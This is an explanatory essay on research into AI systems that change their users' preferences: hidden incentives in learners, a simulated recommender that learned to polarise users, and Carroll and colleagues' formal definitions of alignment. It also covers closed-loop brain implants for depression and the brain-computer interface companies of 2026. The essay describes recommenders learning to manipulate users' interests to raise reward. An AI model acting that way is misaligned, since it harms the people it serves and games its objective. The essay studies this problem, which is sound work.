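A commenter on *Alignment as Neural Integration* objects that evolution kept the brain's two systems working together by putting them in one body, so that neither could live without the other. A superintelligent AI, however, might be able to run a civilisation without humans. An interface modelled on the anterior cingulate cortex could detect a conflict between such an AI and its user, but the AI would have less reason to give way because it would not need the user to survive. The commenter also doubts that human desires are a safe foundation, since people often deny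 them for the sake of goals that outsiders find absurd. An AI layer that acted on the hunger of someone fasting for religious reasons, for example, would work against that person's choice.

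## 2018 to 2024: the mathematics of systems that change what their users want

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, warned that an AI could accidentally corrupt people's values while giving them what they asked for. A machine-learning program that recognises ordinary photographs well can fail on unusual ones, or on ones that somebody has altered slightly to fool it. Dai expected human judgements of value to have the same weakness. An AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral habits no longer fit their situation, or invent pleasures that are irresistible to part of their motivation. It might also answer a request for a moral argument with one that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

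Dai also saw a danger in finding out what people like best. A system that searches thousands of options for the one a person rates highest is doing much the same thing as a researcher who searches for a picture that fools the program. The top-rated option may be good, or the person may have misjudged it.

One researcher replied that people can reason about a gut reaction and notice when it has gone wrong. Dai answered that reasoning and gut reactions often go wrong together, as when people argue themselves into what they already want. Another reader asked how someone's values could be mistaken if those values are the standard. The mathematical work that followed began by asking when a system can raise its own score by changing its users. This question is easier because it can be answered without deciding whether the change is bad.

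### Learners that change their own users

A system that predicts what users will click can improve its score by predicting better or by making the users easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied what happens when a program changes the data it later receives. The data may change because individual users develop new interests, or because some kinds of users leave. If Ruth's company loses every customer who dislikes being soothed, the average evening answer from its customers will rise even though nobody has become happier.

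An incentive to change users exists whenever doing so would raise the score, but a learner may have no way to discover it. For example, if training adjusts a program only on today's result, the program gains nothing from changing users in ways that would raise tomorrow's score. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden. They worry that developers might unknowingly rely on it staying hidden, then reveal it to the learner by changing the training method.

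To test this, they built tasks so simple that any learner able to discover the incentive would follow it. In one, a program plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player cooperates with or betrays the other, against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the program half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. Its training counts only the current round, so it should betray every time, and programs trained by ordinary methods almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies learn side by side and the procedure regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate.

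No one had designed these programs to take the future into account. But a copy that had been cooperating was already benefiting from it when the procedure compared scores, so it was more likely to survive. A company could produce the same effect by running twenty versions of an assistant and copying the ones with the best answers each month. Versions that had made their users easier to soothe would tend to be copied, even if the company trained each version only on the same evening's answer.

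Cooperation also arose without selection among copies. A standard algorithm called Q-learning, set to ignore the future entirely, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. A program that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperation and good results tend to occur together.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Selection among copies made the predictions accurate sooner, but also made readers' interests shift faster and further. The result shows that a new training method can enlarge the shift while the score stays the same. It is not evidence that real readers change this way, because the researchers built these shifts into the simulation. Selection increased the shift only among copies that predicted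 more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly, which suggests that a test on a weak system might miss the problem.

Their remedy, "context swapping", rotates the learners among separate groups of users so that none benefits from the changes it has made. It removed most of the effect in the simple tasks but did not work well in the news simulation. Context swapping would also be hard to use for a companion like Ruth's, which people value because it stays with them and remembers.

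### A recommender that learned to polarise

A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error which series of actions earns the most reward over time. In a recommender trained this way, the incentive to change what users want is explicit, because the reward includes later clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, asked what a news recommender of this kind would learn to do.

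In their example, two students have each clicked on the same three articles about university politics. One is interested in politics, while the other saw friends in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, but they will respond differently to an article about national politics. A realistic model therefore needs a hidden variable for what each user cares about. Reading can change what people care about, so the recommender's choices can alter that variable. The recommender can then get more clicks later by showing articles that change the user's interests.

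Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering when a recommender exploits its influence on users' interests. Their test compares what the system learned to recommend with what it would have learned from the same training if recommendations had no effect on those interests. If the recommendations differ, the system is exploiting its influence. The test is easy to run in a simulation but much harder with real users, because nobody can train a system on real users while preventing its recommendations from affecting their interests.

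Their simulated recommender showed each user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking each of the other kinds. A "moderate left" user began at 30 per cent for left-wing articles, 25 for centrist and 10 for right-wing. Two right-wing users had the mirror-image probabilities, and a centrist user had a 40 per cent chance of clicking a centrist article and 20 per cent for each of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side gradually made partisan users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75 per cent.

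The researchers ran the trained system 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, it showed left-wing and centrist articles for about the first quarter of the time, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. It then collected its reward by returning to left-wing articles. It used its influence on every user except the centrist.

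An illustrative calculation shows why the detour produces more clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks from the strong left user. Suppose instead that eight right-wing articles were enough to push that user to the ceiling. Those eight would get about one click and the remaining 22 articles 16 or 17, for a total of about 17.

As in the news simulation, the researchers built the effect into the simulation themselves. They cite studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, but describe their own version as greatly simplified. They used a basic form of Q-learning because it provably finds the best strategy given enough training, a guarantee that the larger systems companies use don't have. So we can't infer from the experiment how often real feeds polarise people, but it does show that a system can learn to do so even if its instructions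 don't mention opinions.

One way to remove a recommender's incentive to change its user is to model the user's interests once, at the start, and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of the clicks the user makes. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who later becomes interested in politics for their own reasons would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests.

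### Penalising influence or ignoring it

Two proposals from 2022 tried to avoid that drawback. Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed estimating how a recommender would shift its users' preferences and penalising it for the shift. In simulations, they inferred each user's preferences from past behaviour and learned how those preferences tended to change, assuming they knew how preferences lead to choices. The estimates would be less reliable for people who often choose what they don't want, such as Ruth when she is lonely.

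Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed path-specific objectives, which count only some of the causal routes from an action to a reward. A reminder about choir practice might improve Ruth's answer on Thursday because she goes and enjoys it. It might also improve her answers in later weeks by making singing matter more to her. A path-specific objective could count the improvement from the good evening but not the improvement from her changed attitude.

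This removes the reward for changing someone, but the system may still change them as a side effect of actions it takes for other reasons. According to Carroll and colleagues, Farquhar's group showed in its own simulated recommender that such side effects can be harmful. Krueger and colleagues had already distinguished having no incentive to change preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They thought the former was often better, since a good argument should still be able to change a person's mind.

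For that reason, Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition in their 2024 paper. Under it, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every best strategy for meeting it makes the person develop differently than they otherwise would have, whether or not the change raises the score.

### A model in which the person changes

Reinforcement learning usually represents a task as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations, the available actions, how each action changes the situation, and a fixed reward for each step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward depend on a person who can change. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

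- S, the states of the outside world, such as whether there is a rehearsal tonight.
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states. Each one, written θ, includes whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in world s with a person in state θ, leads to world s′ and a person in state θ′.
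- Rθ(s, a, s′), the rating that a person in state θ gives to that step.

Each cognitive state has a rating for every step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different state. The model can therefore represent what Ruth in January thinks of the evenings she will enjoy in December. An ordinary model could include her mood and use the rating she gives at the time, but that would assume that her view at the time is the one that counts.

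A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If a single policy is best by the ratings of every self the person could become, the system can follow it without favoring one self over another. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. The designers then have to choose a formula, U(ξ), that scores a whole history ξ of situations, selves and actions. Each definition of alignment below corresponds to a different choice of U(ξ).

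### Ten days with two selves

Suppose that Ruth is one of two selves each day. R is reflective and slightly prefers support with her friendships and projects, while C craves comfort and strongly prefers soothing. Each day, the assistant either supports or soothes her, and its choice determines which self she is the next day.

| | Support | Soothing |
|---|---|---|
| R's rating | 6 | 5 |
| C's rating | 2 | 9 |
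| Self on the next day | R | C |

Ruth starts as R. If the assistant always supports her, she stays R and rates each of the ten days 6, for a total of 60. If it always soothes her, R rates the first day 5 and C rates the other nine days 9 each, for a total of 5 + 9 × 9 = 86. By R's standards, the ten soothing days would total only 50. By C's standards, they would total 90, and the supportive days would total 20. Always supporting her is therefore the best policy by R's standards, and always soothing her is the best by C's, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

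An assistant that maximises the total of the daily ratings will soothe Ruth from the first day. Compared with supporting her, soothing loses one point that day and gains three on each of the following nine. The assistant would make the same choice even if R hated the first day of soothing and rated it −20, because always soothing would still score 61, one point more than always supporting.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a person who can change once and cannot change back. Suppose the changed person's long-run average rating would be higher than the best average the system could achieve without the change. Then, over a long enough period, a system that maximises the sum of daily ratings will make the change, because the original self's dislike lowers the sum only once, while the gain continues every day.

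### How far ahead the system looks

Making the assistant short-sighted, so that it considers only today's rating, solves the problem only while R rates support above soothing. The margin is one point, 6 to 5. After a quarrel, or once the company finds a more pleasant way to soothe Ruth, R might rate soothing 7. The assistant would then soothe her, and the next day it would compare C's rating of 9 for soothing with her 2 for support. Even if R would later have rated soothing 5 again, the assistant would go on soothing Ruth, because the ratings would now come from C.

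Optimizing over a longer horizon sometimes helps. Clickbait raises engagement today but makes users trust the recommendations less, and a system can only account for that later harm if its horizon is long enough. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also lead a system to build addictive habits in its users, which take too long to increase engagement under a short horizon. The researchers also construct an artificial example in which influence is the best strategy when the horizon is any odd number of steps, but never when it is an even number.

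It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively optimizes. Suppose Ruth's company chooses each reply separately, picking the one its software predicts is most likely to make her renew her subscription. Although the software plans only one reply at a time, its prediction depends on how Ruth and the assistant will behave until the renewal date. If the company keeps deploying the software, collecting results and retraining it, the predictions come to reflect the effects of the software's own later replies. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, this cycle leads to the same policy as long-term reinforcement learning. They add that real users and imperfect data may weaken the effect.

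### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions. Some refer to what would have happened without the system, so the example needs a third option in which the assistant does nothing and Ruth stays as she is. Suppose an idle day scores 5.5 under R and 3 under C. The table shows what each definition would have the assistant do over the ten days.

| Definition | Whose ratings count | Starting from R | Starting from C |
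|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each day's self rates that day | Always soothe | Always soothe |
| Final reward | The self at the end rates every day | Always soothe | Always soothe |
| Initial reward | The self at the start rates every day | Always support | Always soothe |
| Natural shifts reward | Each day goes to the self Ruth would have been without the assistant | Always support | Always soothe |
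| Constrained real-time reward | Each day's self, but the assistant may not alter which selves occur | Always support | Always soothe |
| Myopic reward | Today's self, with no thought for tomorrow | Support | Soothe |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers choose | Support if they choose R, soothe if they choose C | The same |
| ParetoUD | Every self must do at least as well as with no assistant | For example, soothe on two to five days and support on the rest | The same |

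Real-time reward scores each day by the ratings of the person as they are that day, which is close to what recommenders trained by reinforcement learning maximise. It is intuitively appealing because the person living through a day seems the right one to judge it. But it permits any change to the person that produces high enough ratings later, and it assumes that a point from one self is worth as much as a point from another. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a person's original self rates being left alone 5 and the system's interference 0. Interference produces a more enthusiastic self, who rates being left alone 25 and further interference 20. Over ten days, leaving the person alone scores 50, while interfering on the first nine days and stopping on the last scores 185. The system would therefore interfere even though both selves prefer to be left alone, because the enthusiastic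 self gives higher ratings to everything.

Final reward rests on the assumption that people judge best in hindsight. It gives the system even more freedom to influence them, because the judgments they would make along the way don't count. In the example, even an assistant that plans for a single day would soothe Ruth when she is R, because she would then become C and rate the day 9, whereas after support she would still be R and rate it 6. Common methods of training chatbots on human approval resemble this definition, since people judge the answers after reading them.

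Initial reward protects Ruth from all of this if she starts as R, but it locks the craving in if she starts as C. In that case the assistant soothes her every day, and if she woke up as R one morning, it would soothe her back into C, because it still goes by C's ratings. Developers could instead update the assistant each day with the ratings of the current self. It would then respect R's recovery, but a single day of accidental soothing would make it serve C from then on.

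Following someone's initial ratings can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. A system that serves his initial ratings pushes him into poetry. He comes to hate it, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved. An objective can therefore lead a system to change someone even without rewarding it for producing the new self.

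Natural shifts reward, which is close to both 2022 proposals, allows for some growth. If Ruth starts as C but her craving would have faded by the fourth day without the assistant, C's ratings count for the first three days and R's for the other seven. The assistant then soothes her for three days and supports her afterwards. Because it soothed her on the third day, she would still be C on the fourth and would rate the support only 2. Supporting her would still be the right decision by the ratings of R, whom she would have become without the assistant. But if the craving would never have faded on its own, this definition gives the assistant no reason to help her out of it.

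Penalties have a related limitation, which is that the more satisfying the new self finds the change, the larger the penalty has to be. Suppose the designers deduct 3 points for every day on which Ruth is not the self she would have been without the assistant. If she starts as R, always soothing falls from 86 to 59 and always supporting wins by one point. But if C rated soothing 12 instead of 9, always soothing would score 113 before the penalty and 86 after it, so the penalty would be too small. If Ruth starts as C and would have stayed that way, the same rule penalises the assistant for every day of her recovery.

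Constrained real-time reward replaces the 2022 proposal's penalty with a prohibition. The assistant may do whatever pleases Ruth each day as long as she develops exactly as she would have without it. This rules out manipulation, but also teaching, therapy and most other uses of an assistant. In most of the paper's examples, the only action it allows is doing nothing.

With privileged reward, designers decide which self is right. This can be reasonable, and doctors do something similar when they treat a Parkinson's patient who began gambling after starting a new drug. But an AI layer would need such a decision for every part of a person's life, and a company selling subscriptions would have reasons to choose C.

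ParetoUD is the researchers' own attempt to permit good influence without favoring one self over another. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires every self to rate the system's whole course of action at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the system chooses one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other qualifying policy would be better for one self without being worse for another. The system never has to compare R's points with C's, so the more enthusiastic self gains no advantage from its higher ratings.

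In Ruth's case, ten idle days score 55 under R and 30 under C. Always soothing fails because it scores only 50 under R, and always supporting fails because it scores only 20 under C. Three days of soothing and seven of support score 57 under R and 41 under C, both higher than without the assistant. Any plan with two to five days of soothing and the rest support passes. The compromise is sensible, but it depends on the exact scores. If an idle day scored 6 under R instead of 5.5, every soothing day would lower the total under R, and without soothing, every supportive day would lower the total under C, so the only permitted assistant would be one that did nothing.

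Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight definitions either risk causing influence people would not want or are impractically cautious. They support this with small invented cases, and each definition fails in at least one. These cases do not show how often a definition would fail in practice, and such failures might never matter for a device that reminds people to take their blood pressure tablets. They are more likely to matter for an AI layer because it deals with friendships, work, health and mood at once, and its makers would need a definition that handles all of them.

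The model also makes the task easier than it is. It assumes that designers know every self a person could become, how each would rate every action, and what makes the person change from one to another. It also assumes that there is a meaningful version of events in which the system does nothing. For Ruth, that might mean lonely evenings, evenings with her friend, or the same evenings with another company's assistant, and under several of the definitions the system should act differently in each case. The researchers acknowledge both assumptions and argue that choosing among selves would still be difficult even with perfect knowledge.

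### The same numbers with a different story

A better formula might still fail, because the right choice can depend on facts that the ratings leave out. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this −100 at first, but 100 once he becomes a conspiracy theorist. He currently rates being left alone 10. A system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives each day will convert him if it plans for three days or more, since −100 + 100 + 100 is more than 30.

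Carroll and colleagues then describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged, but is glad of it once she has energy. The numbers in her example are the same as in Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only the numbers can't produce both results.

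Ruth's table also fits a man who asks a friend to drag him out running. Let R be the man when he asks and C the keen runner he becomes. R rates staying in bed 6 and running 5, while C rates them 2 and 9. Always running still scores 86, and "locking in the craving" now means keeping up a healthy habit. Few people would object, because he asked for the change and it is good for his health, but the table contains neither fact.

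Carroll and colleagues suggest, but do not develop, an extension that would let people rate changes in themselves as well as actions. The model would then include the man's wish to become a runner and Ruth's wish not to lose interest in singing. But a system can also influence these wishes, which Frankfurt calls second-order desires.

Even if −100 understates how much Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, lowering the rating would not settle the conflict. He could rate the conversion low enough to outweigh everything that follows, but the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings, and the original Bob could lower his again. This could continue indefinitely, and the ratings would no longer measure how much either of them cared.

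### Proposals since 2024

*Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran's 2026 proposal, combines a person's later judgement with limits on how far and how fast a system may change them. The later judgement doesn't help in the ten-day example, because both C, after ten days of soothing, and R, after ten days of support, look back with satisfaction.

The limits do more, but an assistant that maximises daily ratings would use all the change they allow. Suppose the designers let it turn Ruth into C on no more than three of the ten days. Its best plan is to support her for six days and soothe her for the last four. She is then C on days eight, nine and ten, and the total is 36 + 5 + 27 = 68 points, compared with 60 for constant support. The plan also leaves her as C on the eleventh day. If the designers measure the next limit from who she is then, she can drift as far as Gandhi did with his pills.

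Measuring every limit from January would prevent this, but it would also hold Ruth to whoever she was in January. *Alignment as Neural Integration*, also from 2026, describes a milder use of the past, a record of the user's earlier positions. If the assistant only pointed out conflicts with the record and let Ruth decide, it would avoid the strict lock-in of initial reward. But if she began using it during a bad winter, the record would contain C's positions, and the reminders would support the craving.

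Both proposals may still be useful. A limit slows the change and gives Ruth's friends more time to notice it, and a record gives her something to compare herself with. However, neither settles which self the assistant should serve when the two disagree. Carroll and colleagues were cautiously optimistic because people help one another through changes of heart without an agreed theory of whose wishes count, and usually do so in ways others find acceptable. But a friend who helps Ruth knows things about her that no rating contains, and has no financial stake in whether she keeps calling.

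## 2021 to 2026: implants that read a brain state and adjust it

Ruth's assistant has to ask how she feels and wait for an answer, but some implants measure brain activity and respond to it within seconds. This is called closed-loop stimulation. Electrodes record the electrical activity of nearby nerve cells. A processor in the implant then measures a marker, which is a feature of that activity, such as the strength of a rhythm, that researchers have linked to the person's state. If the marker crosses a threshold, the implant delivers current, often to a different part of the brain, then resumes recording. *Biomarkers*, a review of such signals in psychiatry, contrasts this with open-loop stimulation, in which a clinician programs the current in advance and adjusts it by hand after seeing how the patient responds.

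Doctors already use closed-loop stimulation for epilepsy. The implant detects abnormal activity where a patient's seizures begin and delivers current to stop them. In the long-term study of one such device, made by NeuroPace, patients had about 44 per cent fewer seizures after one year, and the median reduction reached about 75 per cent by the ninth, according to *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation*. The patient, the doctor and the manufacturer all want fewer seizures, so the target is easy to agree on, but nobody has a comparable target for how happy a person should be.

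### One woman's depression

*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes the use of the NeuroPace device to treat a 36-year-old woman who had been severely depressed since childhood. Electroconvulsive therapy, magnetic stimulation from outside the skull and about 20 combinations of medicines had failed to help her, according to BBRF's *Positive Preliminary Results in Highly Personalized Deep-Brain Stimulation Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression*.

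The researchers first had to find out which brain activity correlated with her depression. In October 2019, surgeons placed ten temporary electrodes in areas linked to emotion on both sides of her brain, including the amygdala and the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, which belong to the brain's reward pathway. Over ten days she completed 335 symptom scales. She also recalled events from her life, watched films and used social media so that her mood would vary.

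A computer program sorted her ratings into two states, high and low severity. The researchers then compared these states in 35 recordings of 15 minutes each, taken while she rested and at least an hour away from any stimulation. A fast rhythm called gamma was stronger in the amygdala when her symptoms were worse, and it alone identified her state with an average accuracy of 77 per cent. With so few recordings, a program that searches hundreds of features can find one that fits by luck. The same rhythm tracked her ratings again in later recordings from the permanent implant, which is more convincing evidence.

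To decide where to stimulate, the researchers tried different sites and recorded the effect on her symptoms. Current in the right ventral capsule and striatum improved them on 11 of 13 trials. Surgeons then implanted the permanent device with one lead there and another in the right amygdala. The device only recorded while the researchers adjusted its detection settings, until they switched on the stimulation on day 74. From then on, whenever gamma activity in the amygdala crossed a threshold within a two-second window, the device sent six seconds of current to the ventral capsule and striatum. The researchers had chosen a current too weak for her to feel.

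By the next morning, her own rating of her depression had fallen from 77 to 23. Her score on a standard clinical scale was 33 before treatment and 14 after twelve days, and several months later it dropped below 10, which counts as remission. Scangos and colleagues point out that only about 3.5 per cent of people with depression this resistant recover within a year of ordinary treatment, so she probably didn't improve by coincidence. But she was only one patient, she had no sham treatment for comparison after day 74, and the clinicians sometimes knew when the current was on. The researchers say the study was not meant to show whether the treatment works.

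The study also doesn't show how much the loop contributed. The device detected the marker 468 times a day on average. Stimulation in the evening disturbed the woman's sleep, so the researchers capped it at 300 bursts a day, or 30 minutes in total, and restarted the count at seven each morning. The device reached the cap on 81 per cent of days, on average at 7.40 in the evening. On those days she received the same amount of stimulation, and only its timing depended on her brain activity. Three hundred bursts at regular intervals might have worked just as well.

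### Later trials

Constant stimulation for depression had mixed results, and closed-loop treatment is partly an attempt to find out why. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* describes a trial in which 10 of 25 patients improved significantly, and another in which more than 80 per cent responded after six months, though all the patients knew they were being treated. Two large trials ended early because interim analyses found no significant difference between stimulated patients and controls.

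Patients may need electrical current in different parts of the brain and at different times. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* describes how exploring many brain areas before placing a permanent implant can help find the right site, since researchers know too little about psychiatric symptoms to choose it in advance. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called this exploration a traumatic procedure that doctors had previously reserved for severe epilepsy, and hoped that brain scans might eventually replace it.

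Markers also differ between patients and brain areas. Sameer Sheth's laboratory monitored three people with severe depression for nine days and reported in *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* that they were less depressed when fast activity in the prefrontal cortex was stronger and slow activity was weaker. Scangos's patient was more depressed when fast activity in her amygdala was stronger. A device that treated fast activity in any brain area as a sign of depression could stimulate some people when they felt best.

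Valerie Voon's team studied a larger group of 26 patients, according to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*. They recorded a slower rhythm, theta, in a small region called the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis. The rhythm's strength soon after surgery predicted how patients would be doing up to a year later, and in later recordings it rose and fell with passing anxiety. Stimulation also weakened the rhythm. This makes the rhythm a good candidate for a closed loop, but the study only measured it and didn't use it to control the current.

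In *A pilot study of closed-loop neuromodulation for treatment-resistant post-traumatic stress disorder*, Gill, Schneiders and colleagues (2023) treated two men with an implant that responded to their brain activity. Slow activity in the amygdala triggered the current, and the men's symptoms eased over a year. Those two men and Scangos's patient are too few to show how often such treatment succeeds. A proper trial would be randomised and double-blind, and would have to find a separate brain-activity marker and stimulation site for each participant.

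Treatment for Parkinson's disease has advanced further. In February 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an adaptive stimulator made by Medtronic. The device tracks a brain rhythm that tends to be strong when patients are stiff and slow, and it varies the current within limits that a clinician sets. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on the website of MIT's computing college, says that adaptive stimulation steadies symptoms and reduces side effects in ways constant stimulation cannot. It cites a 2025 trial by Helen Bronte-Stewart and colleagues, but the trial was not randomised, so it can't fully support that comparison.

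The implant adjusts its current using a marker of movement. Giving less current when the patient needs less might have helped the Dutch man who had to choose between mania and immobility. But if a current that eased his stiffness also made him manic, the implant would detect only the improvement in his movement.

### Where the goal enters

The goal of Scangos's device came from a series of practical decisions, most of which the researchers made, rather than from an instruction like "make her happy".

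| Decision | How the researchers reached it | What another choice might have done |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a bad state | They sorted the patient's ratings of depression and anxiety | Ratings of guilt or boredom could have led to a different marker |
| Where to stimulate | They compared her reports from several sites | The treatment could have relieved different symptoms |
| When to stimulate | They tuned the threshold over two and a half months | A lower threshold would have treated milder dips in mood |
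| Strength and length of a burst | They looked for a dose that worked without her noticing it | She could have felt each burst, and perhaps come to want it |
| Daily limit | They capped the bursts because evening stimulation disturbed her sleep | She would have had more stimulation and less sleep |

The choice of where to stimulate the brain may matter most. In the same patient, stimulation at different sites reduced anxiety, boosted energy or restored pleasure, according to UCSF's *Personalized Brain Stimulation Alleviates Severe Depression Symptoms* (2021). Someone had to decide which of these effects she needed. A calm person with little energy and an energetic person with some anxiety might have the same depression score while leading different lives.

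The patient influenced these decisions through her ratings and preferences during testing. She liked the chosen stimulation site best and found it pleasurable and energising. But she had no dial to control the stimulation. Portenoy's patient had shown the danger of giving people one. As a further precaution, the bursts were imperceptible during treatment, so Scangos's patient couldn't have used a dial to chase a sensation. She had agreed to the treatment and knew the device was on, so nobody was deceiving her, but when she felt good, she couldn't tell whether a burst had just lifted her mood.

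The rule that triggered the bursts was fixed. The researchers used her ratings to help write it, but the device did not update it from later ratings. A controller could instead keep learning by trying different settings and keeping those that produced better ratings. For the German man who asked to be a little happier, a controller that tried to raise well-being and lower anxiety would have settled on 4 volts, where his ratings were best. His doctor chose 3 volts, based on a medical standard that the ratings didn't reflect.

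Learning has advantages, though, because a fixed rule can become outdated if the electrodes shift or the brain adapts. Scangos and colleagues list gradual changes in the marker as a topic for further research. A clinician who sees the patient every few months could miss such a change for weeks.

It is hard to get ratings that the treatment hasn't already influenced. When the researchers looked for the marker, they used only recordings made at least an hour away from any stimulation. Once treatment began, that was no longer possible during a normal day, because 300 bursts between 7 a.m. and 7.40 p.m. average one every two and a half minutes. A controller that learned from her daytime ratings would be learning from a person it was already stimulating, so it would again have the incentive to influence her that Carroll and colleagues described. Doctors could occasionally switch the device off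 for a morning to check, but she might spend that morning depressed.

Clinicians could also let the software update how it recognizes a bad state while they kept control of the stimulation site and the maximum dose. This would limit how far the software could push someone, but if it gradually came to classify ordinary sadness as a bad state, it would treat that sadness while staying within the clinicians' limits.

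*Superintelligence, Superintimate* reports that ethicists also worry that such systems may steer people toward "designer-selected goals" in the name of therapy. In Scangos's case, the designers' goal was close to the patient's, since both wanted her depression to lift. The worry would be greater if a patient used a device for years after recovering, because she and the designers could then disagree about how cheerful, calm or driven she should be.

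### What patients say about control and loss

Scangos's patient told *The New York Times*, in remarks that BBRF reproduces, that her suicidal thoughts disappeared within weeks and that "my lens of the world changed" more gradually afterwards. She described the change as a recovery, saying that the device let her return to her best self. Her depression had begun in childhood, so, as with Mr. B., "return" may describe how the change felt more than an actual return to an earlier state.

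Other patients are less sure which of their behavior is their own. In a 2016 study led by Eran Klein, a man who had used a stimulator for depression for seven years told a focus group that he had begun to wonder whether his way of dealing with people came from the device, the illness or himself. His device didn't use closed-loop control, so that can't explain his uncertainty. Closed-loop control could make the question harder to answer, since the current would vary with his mood and he would have no steady level of stimulation to get used to.

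The strongest attachment to a brain implant on record involved a device that gave no stimulation. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019), by Frederic Gilbert and colleagues, reports interviews with six people with epilepsy who had taken part in an Australian trial of the device, which recorded brain activity and warned them when a seizure was likely. Their reactions differed widely. One woman used the warnings to prepare for seizures, and over time she came to regard the device as part of who she was. When the company behind the device ran out of money, surgeons removed her implant although she wanted to keep it. She described this as losing part of herself.

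Her case suggests that an implant can change a person without acting on the brain. This one gave her information, and she reorganised her life and her confidence around it. She endorsed the change, but it depended on a company she didn't control. A person might accept an AI layer on reasonable terms, become someone who relies on it, and then find that its maker has discontinued or changed the product. Six interviews can't show how common this is, and people with fewer seizures might be much less affected by having an implant removed.

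Designers can also protect a user's control in small ways. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a Stanford study in which electrodes picked up words that participants said silently to themselves. Researchers designed the system to start decoding only after a participant silently said the passphrase "chitty chitty bang bang". This keeps private thoughts from reaching the computer by accident. A passphrase would be less useful for a mood implant, which has to keep recording to detect when something is wrong.

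### The companies in late 2026

The best-known companies are mostly building devices that read movement signals for people with paralysis. On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA had allowed it to begin LINK, which it calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is the large study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. According to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026), the implant's electrodes pick up activity related to movement, and software turns it into computer commands. The participants will have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary muscles.

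Participants spend about 24 months in the trial, and the FDA might then need another 12 to 18 months to consider an application, according to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026). So Neuralink is unlikely to sell the device for several years. More than 30 people have received its implants in earlier studies, seven of them in Britain, according to UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, a page from the London hospital that runs the trial there. In the first patient, some of the threads that carry the electrodes slipped out of place within weeks, and Neuralink changed its software to make up for the lost signals.

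The implants have helped some of these people a lot, though most of the figures come from Neuralink. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's announcements, reports that several participants could send 8 to 10 bits per second, about as much as a non-disabled person using a mouse. In 2024, Musk set a five-year target of about 100,000 times that speed. One participant, a medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day.

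Synchron, a competitor of Neuralink, avoids opening the skull by threading a mesh tube of electrodes through a vein in the neck until it rests near the part of the brain that controls movement. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* reports that the company's six-person American study found no serious harm from the device to the brain or blood vessels in a year. Ten people in the United States and Australia received the first version. In 2026 Synchron began testing a wireless version, then paused the trials because of a fault in the cable between the implant and its electronics. The company says it made the decision itself and found no safety problem, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), which draws on an investigation by *Wired*.

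Precision Neuroscience places a thin electrode array on the surface of the brain without piercing it. In a July announcement, Precision Neuroscience (2026) said that surgeons had used the array in almost 100 patients, but that its study of long-term implants had not started. Paradromics has implanted its device in a first patient at the University of Michigan, in a study intended to restore speech and computer control. None of these companies is testing whether its interface can regulate a person's mood.

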